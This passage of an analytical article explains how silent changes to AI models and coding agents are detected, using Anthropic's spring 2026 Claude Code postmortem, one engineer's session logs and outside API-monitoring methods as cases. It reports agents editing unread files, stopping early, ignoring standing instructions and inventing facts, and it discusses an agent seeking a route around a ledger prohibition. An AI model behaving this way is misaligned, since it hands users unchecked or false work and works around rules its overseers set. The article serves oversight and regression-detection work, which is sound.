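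A cleaner test would run the old and new weights on the same long tasks, with the same harness and reasoning setting, and compare how each agent investigates and checks its work. Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol comes fairly close, but the action counts are hard to compare because the newer model tends to edit through scripts.

### When the new choices are intended

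Developers often intend a new model to choose differently. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, after months of public criticism of chatbots that encouraged delusions. Many users still complained about the new model, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Their complaints were good evidence that behaviour had changed, but not that it had got worse. Similarly, if an updated agent earns less because it refuses to fix prices, the lower profits are a poor reason to call the update a regression.

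The developer's published priorities are a better standard than popularity. The trial users liked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, but it did what the Model Spec discourages, so it was a regression by OpenAI's own standard. Published priorities are less decisive for agents, because the right choice often depends on the customer. If the retrained invoicing agent stopped to ask about the ledger folder instead of looking for a longer route, the developer might welcome the caution, but the company might be unhappy with an unfinished repair, particularly if it had left the job to run overnight with nobody there to answer.

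## How the Claude Code regressions of spring 2026 were found

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that it had become careless. They said it edited files without reading them, stopped early and ignored instructions, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening the model. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, instead traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

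| Change | In effect | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March to 10 April | Faster return to an idle session | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

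### The lower default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. Some users then reported that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default.

Users soon began reporting that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a visible effort selector so users could switch back, but most stayed on medium effort. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The controlled runs with Opus 4.8 showed how lower effort can make an agent read and check less while its weights stay the same.

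The end date in the table probably does not hold for everyone. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, version 2.1.94 restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through an API key or a cloud platform. *Claude Code Digest* (2026) dates that version to 7 April. Anthropic's documentation does not list the same change for Pro and Max subscribers until its digest for the week after 17 April. Someone who compared a Max subscriber's sessions from before and after 7 April to see whether restoring the default had helped might therefore have been looking at medium effort in both periods.

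### How the caching bug removed the agent's reasons

Claude Code sends the model the full visible history with every request. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of that history in a cache, and they delete the copy after a period of inactivity. If a user returns after a long break, the servers have to process the whole history again.

Anthropic's engineers wanted to make that return cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop its older reasoning once, leaving less text to process, and then keep all new reasoning. It dropped the older reasoning using an API option that keeps only the most recent block, but a bug left the option on for every later request in that session.

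Suppose the invoicing agent has written three blocks of reasoning, A, B and C, by lunchtime. In A it concludes that the program rounds amounts twice. In B it rejects a change to the database because another program reads the same table. In C it chooses to edit the shared helper file. The programmer comes back after 70 minutes and sends a message, which starts a new turn. The agent writes one new block of reasoning in that turn and in each later one.

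| Turn after the break | Earlier reasoning the agent should see | Earlier reasoning it saw with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | C, D | D |
| 3 | C, D, E | E |
| 4 | C, D, E, F | F |

In the first turn, the faulty program works as intended. Its behavior first differs from the intended behavior in the second turn, and the difference grows with each turn. By the fourth, the agent can see the test results and that it edited the helper file, but C, which explains the edit, is gone. So the agent may investigate the same question again or undo a sound decision.

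A message sent while the agent was waiting for a tool's results made this worse. If the programmer typed "check the credit notes too" during a search, the message started a new turn and the program dropped the reasoning behind the search. The agent then received the results with no record of why it had searched. Anthropic says users noticed this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

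Unlike compaction, the bug removed only reasoning. A ledger rule in the opening message would have stayed in the context, so the agent would have kept the prohibition but lost its own plan for working around it. The bug also changed the earlier part of the history at each turn, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

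It is less clear how much the lost reasoning harmed finished work. In Salle and colleagues' small PaperBench test, Opus 4.6 had performed adequately without its older reasoning, and the postmortem gives no failure rate for affected sessions.

### One team's logs

On 2 April, before Anthropic had explained any of this, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the issue's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". The analysis used the session logs of a collaborator, Ben Vanik. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from his data, and Vanik also published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

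The logs cover 30 January to 1 April and contain 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. They come from four projects, mostly in low-level systems programming. Vanik divided the logs into periods.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
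| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, the agent typically read the target file and related files, searched for other uses of the code and then made a precise edit. Later it often read only the target file, or edited it without reading it at all. It sometimes inserted new code between a comment and the function it described. It also broke coding conventions from CLAUDE.md that were still in its context, such as a ban on abbreviated variable names, though Vanik gives no counts for these.

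Vanik had also written a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. It searches the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point", "known limitation" and "should I continue", and if it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts the agent to continue. According to Vanik's analysis, the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that date.

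The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vanik doesn't say when he installed the hook. He added each phrase after a particular incident and says the hook was unnecessary in the good period. If he installed it around 8 March, it could not have fired earlier. The totals also don't match. The five categories of violation add up to 149, while the daily counts, which leave out one project, add up to 176.

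The hook also treats every request for permission as a fault. An invoicing agent that stopped to ask about the ledger folder might trigger it and be told to continue. More frequent triggers could mean that an agent is giving up early, or that it has become more careful about acting without approval.

The baseline for the other measures is small. Vanik reports 72 edits to unread files in the first period, or 6.2% of all edits, which implies about 1,200 edits in two weeks. The same calculation gives about 14,400 for the second period and 14,900 for the third. His work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. New code may need less reading than old code. No earlier baseline is available because Claude had deleted most of his January logs.

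One of the most repeated figures from the analysis, an 80-fold rise in Vanik's API requests from February to March, is almost certainly wrong. In the analysis, his estimated costs also rose from $345 to $42,121, although he typed about as many prompts in both months. But the February data contain only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so most of the February requests seem to be missing.

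These problems do not explain the whole pattern. Reads and edits were counted mechanically, the later figures are based on thousands of edits, and Vanik interrupted the agent more often as it read less. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Laurenzo also wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The logs are good evidence that the agent worked differently for this team in March, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

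### Hidden reasoning and missing reasoning

Vanik blamed the decline on a cut in reasoning, which he said Anthropic had then hidden. Between 5 and 12 March, the share of reasoning blocks with no readable text rose from 1.5% to 100%. It passed half on 8 March, which he gave as the day users reported the decline.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the issue and on the forum Hacker News that the change affected only what users could see. He said the model reasoned as before, but the program no longer displayed the reasoning or saved it in local logs. He suggested that Claude had found no reasoning in the logs and wrongly concluded that none had taken place.

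Vanik's own figures support Cherny on this point. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string of characters whose length tracked the length of the reasoning while both were visible (a correlation of 0.97). Based on the signatures, the estimated length of a typical block was 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden. The estimate had therefore fallen weeks before the reasoning was hidden, and it did not fall further when that happened.

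Cherny offered two explanations for the earlier fall. Adaptive reasoning had become the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and Claude Code had moved to medium effort on 3 March (the postmortem says 4 March). Only the first change came early enough to explain the shorter reasoning in February.

He advised people to raise the effort setting, but some had already done so. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude Code was sloppy and ignored instructions even at maximum effort (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

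In a later reply, Cherny described five session transcripts that a user had submitted. Every request had used high effort, but the model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive reasoning was giving some turns too little reasoning, and he suggested switching it off until the model team had investigated.

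This is the most direct evidence from the incident that missing reasoning accompanied bad answers, but it comes from five transcripts that a dissatisfied user had picked out. Cherny did not say how often the model skipped reasoning and still answered correctly. If most easy turns had no reasoning, finding none in the bad ones would mean less. Reports on the workaround, switching off adaptive reasoning, conflicted. One user said it made a huge difference, but another, who had been sending Cherny transcripts, kept getting poor results.

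### Matching the causes to the dates

Anthropic's three causes do not cover everything in Vanik's logs. A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out several explanations.

| What the logs show | Changes early enough to explain it | Changes that came too late |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit fall to about 3 in the second half of February | Opus 4.6 with adaptive reasoning; a different mix of work | All three changes in the postmortem |
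| Stop-hook violations from 8 to 25 March | The same, plus lower effort | Caching bug, length limits |
| Interruptions rise from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls after 23 March | The same, plus the caching bug for most of the period | Length limits |

More than three quarters of the fall in reads per edit happened before Anthropic lowered the default. The ratio fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week. The timing fits adaptive reasoning, but adaptive reasoning arrived together with Opus 4.6, which had new weights. The fall could have come from new habits in the agent, less reasoning on some turns, or a programmer moving from studying old code to writing new code.

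The lower default remains a plausible contributor to the violations in March. The violations began four days after the change, and NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* shows that it applied to Max subscribers such as Vanik. But he may have changed the setting himself, and other things changed in the same weeks. For example, Anthropic made a one-million-token context window the default for Max, Team and Enterprise customers. Logs of ordinary work cannot separate these causes, but rerunning some of February's tasks in March, at high effort and without adaptive reasoning, could have separated some of them.

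Anthropic doesn't list adaptive reasoning among the causes in its postmortem, or explain there what became of Cherny's finding. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned developer blog that had made the finding central to its account, later suggested that the caching bug or the lower default might explain it, or that the hypothesis had not held up under investigation. The default cannot explain it, since those sessions used high effort. The caching bug is also an unlikely explanation, because it deleted reasoning from earlier turns, whereas Cherny described turns in which the model had produced none. He may have misread the cause, or adaptive reasoning may have been a fourth problem that Anthropic chose not to count as a regression.

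In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame. This is right for the three listed faults, which were all in the harness. But it can't be extended to every complaint, because under adaptive reasoning the model itself determines how much it reasons.

Outside investigators also confused two caching problems. Sean Swanson analysed 119,866 API calls and found that from 6 March, Claude Code began storing much of its cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. Agent Hypervisor first treated this as deliberate cost-cutting and then, after the postmortem, attributed it to the bug of 26 March. The bug could not have caused a change that began 20 days earlier, and Anthropic staff had confirmed that the shorter storage time was intentional. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records a separate fix on 14 April for subscribers whose storage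 time had dropped to five minutes because they had turned off usage reporting. Swanson's measurement was sound, but the shorter storage time and the bug could both make users reach their limits faster.

Many users suspected that Anthropic made the effort change because it was short of computing power. The company told Axios for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) that the change had nothing to do with computing limits or with Mythos, its next model. People outside the company cannot determine the motive from their own logs.

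### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague decline with no clear starting point. The company's checks missed each fault in a different way.

Anthropic's evaluations showed that lower effort made results slightly worse on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the shorter waits to be worth it. Long jobs could still have been seriously harmed, because small losses at each step add up. The postmortem does not break the results down by task length, so we don't know whether this happened.

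The caching bug went unnoticed in several human and automated code reviews, in unit and end-to-end tests, and in use by Anthropic's own staff. To trigger it, a tester had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, resume it and continue for at least two turns. A test that checked only the first turn after the break would have shown the intended behaviour.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One changed how messages queued on the servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public build. So although customers reported that Claude Code was forgetful, it usually worked when the engineers tried it. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

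The bug also arose from the interaction between the API, the model's reasoning feature and the part of Claude Code that manages history. Anthropic later ran its automated review tool again on the code changes that had introduced the bug. The tool found it when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant repositories, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. This suggests that a reviewer needs to see the code for all the interacting parts, but the engineers already knew there was a bug to find, and the postmortem does not report how many false alarms the tool raised on sound code.

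Anthropic introduced the length limits to tune Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which writes more than its predecessor. It added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, saw no regression in its chosen evaluations and released it with the new model on 16 April.

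Anthropic's engineers found the damage while investigating the other complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The postmortem doesn't give a margin of error for that figure or specify whether it is in percentage points or a share of the original score. When a team runs many evaluations, one score may drop by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. It is also uncertain how the limit did harm. An agent may use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and plans to do next, and 25 words leave little room for either.

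Users had little chance of identifying this change. Anthropic's release notes for 16 April list more than 30 changes, including Opus 4.7 and a new effort level, but they don't mention the length limits. Anyone who noticed worse work that day would reasonably have blamed the new model.

Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted reproducible examples. Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive, but noted that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

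### What Anthropic promised to change

Most of the promised measures correspond to a particular fault.

| Promised measure | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code | Caching bug |
| The code review tool will see additional repositories, and customers will get the improved version | Caching bug |
| Every change to the system prompt will go through broad evaluations on each model, with continued ablations | Length limits |
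| New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit | Length limits |
| Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model | Length limits |
| Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release | Mainly the lower default |

Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

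The prompt measures have the best supporting evidence, because broader evaluations and ablations did find the fault once Anthropic used them. Wider use of the public build would help less with a bug that stayed hidden even there. A gradual release limits how many people a bad change reaches, but someone still has to notice the harm, and in March the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.

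None of the measures tracks how the agent works, such as how many files it reads before an edit. Vanik had proposed something close to that, suggesting that Anthropic count stop-hook violations, or corrections such as "you're not done", across all its users as an early warning. Such a count would have its own errors, but nobody would have to guess in advance which task a change might damage.

Automated review has since become more important to Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of the program's code and that, according to Anthropic, nobody has a complete picture of it. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

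Five months after the postmortem, Claude Code still had faults like the one of 26 March and sometimes discarded reasoning it should have kept. Version 2.1.267, released in September 2026, contained 39 bug fixes, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) counts eight that dealt with lost cache or lost reasoning. The count doesn't show how serious these faults were, and better checks may have helped to find them.

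## Detecting undisclosed model changes from outside

Claude Code's users could at least study their own session logs. A company that reaches a model only through an API sees just its own requests, the answers, and the name the provider gives the model. It can still easily tell whether the answers have changed, but telling whether they have got worse is much harder.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

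In an early and much-disputed study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered through its API. In the first version of the study, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

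But all 500 numbers were prime. A critical reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, describes a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither seemed able to tell the two apart, and only the usual guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy across all 1,000 numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This drop may not reflect a real loss of ability, because their composites were easier than the critics'. The critics had excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "composite" to those and "prime" to everything else would also score about 84%. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked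 this way, but one of its printed March answers wrongly gives 4,323 as not divisible by 3.

The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Asking for steps had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June.

The coding results depended on format. Chen and colleagues asked for "the code only" on 50 easy problems, and the share of answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March.

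The critics distinguish capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They concluded that the study showed no loss of capability, and the evidence supports them, but a customer's software depends on behaviour. A program that ran the June answers directly would have broken, even though the code inside them was better. A change in format can also help such software. In a question-answering agent built with LangChain, a software framework, GPT-4's exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often did not follow the format that the harness required.

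The study used a control worth copying: it measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so randomness could not explain the change. Tests for undisclosed changes use the same logic, checking whether old and new answers differ more than repeated answers from one unchanged system do.

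### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this logic into a formal test. The customer needs a reference sample, either from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. A closed model has no published weights, so the customer has to save answers from the API before the model changes.

In the main version, the customer sends 25 prompts ten times each and collects continuations of up to 50 tokens. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

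distance = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each sample, but at only 9 between the old and new samples. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and count how often the distance between the groups is at least 6.

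With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that the team had watermarked or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Training on code changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for the test to detect, another sign that retraining is hard to confine to one kind of task.

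In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. On smaller models, the test detected changes less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is little better than a false-alarm rate. The kind of quantization may explain part of the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues also found the mildest kind hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also warns that different serving software can make identical weights look different. This would be a false alarm for someone checking which weights a provider uses, but a real change for a customer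 comparing an endpoint with its own past behavior.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Sampled text reveals little of what a model computes, because each token shows only which candidate was chosen. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the leading candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes from these values by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token in reply.

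The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the servers process each request alongside other people's. The method therefore averages each candidate token's log probability over repeated requests, separately for the periods before and after a given date. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two averages across all the candidates. With two candidates, if one average moved from −1.2 to −1.5 and the other from −2.0 to −1.9, the statistic would be (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. Again, shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large a statistic chance would produce.

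The evaluation used 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method ranked the altered one as more changed 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for model equality testing. The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's 24 answers from one day with the next day's and flagged only differences that were large both in absolute terms and relative to that endpoint's usual variation. This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

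Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the team asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because about four fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. Endpoints from OpenAI, Azure and xAI also changed less often, with three changes in about 11 years of combined monitoring, compared with 34 in about 32 years for the other endpoints. A host can change the precision or serving software of an open model as easily as a developer can change its own model, though customers might expect a model with published weights to be stable.

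The method works only where the API returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Access can also disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens. A test of the first token could also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a stronger tendency to end answers early.

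Outside tests can also miss rare faults. Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, a tester sending one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days, and the daily average would barely move. An alarm that compares each day only with the day before could also miss a gradual rollout.

### Choosing inputs near a tie

When an API returns only text, a customer can look for prompts where the model's top two tokens have almost equal scores. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs. They depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always chooses the token with the highest score, unless two are tied.

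With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is its lead in score and T is the temperature. The table shows the effect of a small update that raises d by 0.01.

| Lead before and after the update | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0.01 | 50.0%, then 50.2% | 50.0%, then over 99.9% |
| 1, then 1.01 | 73.1%, then 73.3% | 100%, then 100% |

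The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change to the model grows without limit on tied prompts and vanishes on all others. At low temperature, a tiny update is therefore easy to detect only on a tied prompt.

To find border inputs, prompts on which the model's top answers are tied, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and server noise make such ties common in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The customer samples each border input 50 times as a reference and later sends five of them three times each to check for a change. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the reference and later answers (half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's frequency), averaged over the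 prompts.

With only three requests, two equally likely tokens will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, even if nothing has changed. Using several prompts reduces this noise. In live monitoring, the team also counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, which delays any warning.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these took place on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. None of the 37 earlier suspicions had confirmation this strong.

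In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the team found border inputs on 78%. The search excluded expensive endpoints, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible word came only after that reasoning.

The three methods compare as follows at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Requests per hour | Cost per year | Main blind spot |
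|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 25, with answers of up to 50 tokens | $146 | Changes too small to show in a few sampled answers |
| Log-probability tracking | 1, with a one-token answer | $0.14 | APIs that return no probabilities |
| Border inputs | 15, with one-token answers | About $2.20 | Models that hide their reasoning |

At this pace, the first two take about ten hours to collect a new sample of the size used in the experiments, while the border-input figure is enough for a full check every hour.

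### Why a changed answer is not worse planning

If the company had tracked the model behind its invoicing agent, an alarm on Wednesday night would have shown that Thursday's model, or the servers running it, differed from Monday's. The company still would not have known whether the agent now read fewer files or had become more careful about the ledger folder, because the reply to "x" involves no plan and no conflict between instructions.

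The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Chauvin and colleagues detected one change that altered the returned tokens but not their probabilities, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text. More sensitive tests will detect more harmless changes.

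*AgentProv* (2026) uses a test that is closer to an agent's work. It presents a model with set situations, records which tool the model chooses in each, and compares those choices using the same kind of distance. For the invoicing agent, a situation might offer a choice between reading another file, editing the helper and asking the programmer. A shift from reading to editing would be a reason to investigate further. But each situation tests only one choice, so detecting changes in how an agent plans over several hours requires measuring whole tasks.

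These tests can also miss changes to the product, because they send their own requests and bypass the customer's harness. Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 to three harness changes that did not affect the API. A monitor sending "x" to the API could have run throughout those seven weeks without detecting any of the changes.

A steady record from the API would still have been useful evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model, and would have suggested that the problem was in the harness. It would not have settled the question, because a provider can serve its own product differently from its API.

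### Daily trackers of coding agents

An outsider has to run the whole product to catch harness faults. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that each day runs Claude Code's own command-line program on 50 software tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and publishes the pass rate.

Fifty tasks a day are too few to show most regressions. By the tracker's thresholds, the pass rate has to move by 13.8 percentage points in a day to stand out from chance. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 results, about a week's worth, and to 2.3 points with 1,400. Anthropic's length limits lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% and lasted four days. The tracker would have collected about 200 results in those four days, enough to detect only a drop of roughly seven points or more.

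A tracker also finds only the faults that its runs trigger. The caching bug of March 2026 appeared only after an idle hour, and automated benchmarks don't normally pause that long.

The closest case to a detection came in January 2026. In a public discussion of a tracker's daily results for Claude Code, a member of the Claude Code team acknowledged a harness fault that Anthropic had introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. The team member thanked people for reporting the problem but did not say whether the tracker had led Anthropic to it. The tracker would have collected about 100 results in those two days, enough to detect only a drop of around ten points or more.

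Larger samples would help, but they are expensive. The tracker's operators put the cost of their 50 daily runs at $100 to $150 at API prices and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. DailyBench, an earlier project that tested five models four times a day on general questions, stopped after 40 days because, according to Chauvin and colleagues, it cost $5 a day. That $5 could pay for decades of log-probability tracking, so it makes sense to run the tracking constantly and the more expensive test when the tracking raises an alarm, with some regular full runs to catch changes in the harness.

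### What providers disclose

Customers would have less need to detect model changes themselves if providers announced them. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much providers disclose. They used public documents and ordinary API access to score nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host other companies' models. Their 29 main questions covered version names, changelogs, retirement policies and whether safety evaluations identify the version a customer receives. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score.

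The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Publish which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in their notes | 2 of 9 |
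| Let an outsider verify that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Changelogs covered launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only three or four of the nine changelogs documented behaviour changes (the paper gives both figures). DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months, but it published those releases, so an attentive customer could follow them. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

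The scores measure openness rather than stability. A company that never altered a released model would have no behaviour changes to document. Some of the gaps look avoidable. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash (a code calculated from its contents) and keeps old versions available, so a customer can check that today's version is the one it tested.

Contracts can limit outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader clauses about competing products. Cohere's terms explicitly ban benchmarking. It is uncertain whether a customer's hourly "x" would count as benchmarking, but a company that plans to publish its results should read the terms first.

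### What European rules require

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU's AI Act requires documentation, transparency and monitoring after release for general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice adds measures on keeping the documentation current and reporting updates. Both rely on terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or evaluate the model again. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for substantial modification based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning, so it misses changes to a system prompt or a default reasoning effort, which take no training.

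Abraham and Bucknall propose different requirements for three kinds of change. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to components such as the system prompt, routing, tool access or reasoning budget would require a public log entry within a set time. They don't settle on thresholds, and they acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifted.

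The log entries would have helped most in the Claude Code case, where they would have dated the lower default and the length limits. They would have helped less with the caching bug, because nobody can disclose a fault they don't know about, and the proposal's list of components does not include the handling of an agent's history. If it did, an entry for 26 March recording that Claude Code now cleared old reasoning after an idle hour would have shown users where to look when their sessions lost earlier context.

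## What to measure in long-running tasks

A public log can show that the invoicing agent changed on a certain day, but not whether the agent now reads less code, forgets its rules or favours different goals. To find out, the company has to measure how the agent works before and after the change. It already has most of the data it needs, because the harness keeps a trajectory of each job.

Ten process signals cover most of the faults in the earlier cases. Four measure planning depth, three measure continuity (whether the agent carries its rules, results and plans through a long job), and three measure priorities. Any of them can also change for a harmless reason. They are designed for coding agents, so an agent that handles customer complaints, for example, would need its own equivalents of reading, editing and testing.

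### Planning depth

| Signal | Counting rule | Fault it could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the first edit | Number of different files whose contents the agent saw before its first edit | The agent edits code it does not understand | The bug sits in a small, tidy part of the program |
| Checking after the last edit | Runs with a test or an inspection of the changes after the last edit ÷ runs with at least one edit | The agent hands over unchecked work | The agent reached a limit before it could check |
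| Turns with no reasoning | Turns without reasoning ÷ turns where the log can show whether there was any | The model skips reasoning on hard decisions | The turns were easy |
| Early stopping | Runs the agent ended with required work undone and no question asked ÷ all runs the agent ended | The agent gives up too soon | The job was impossible as described |

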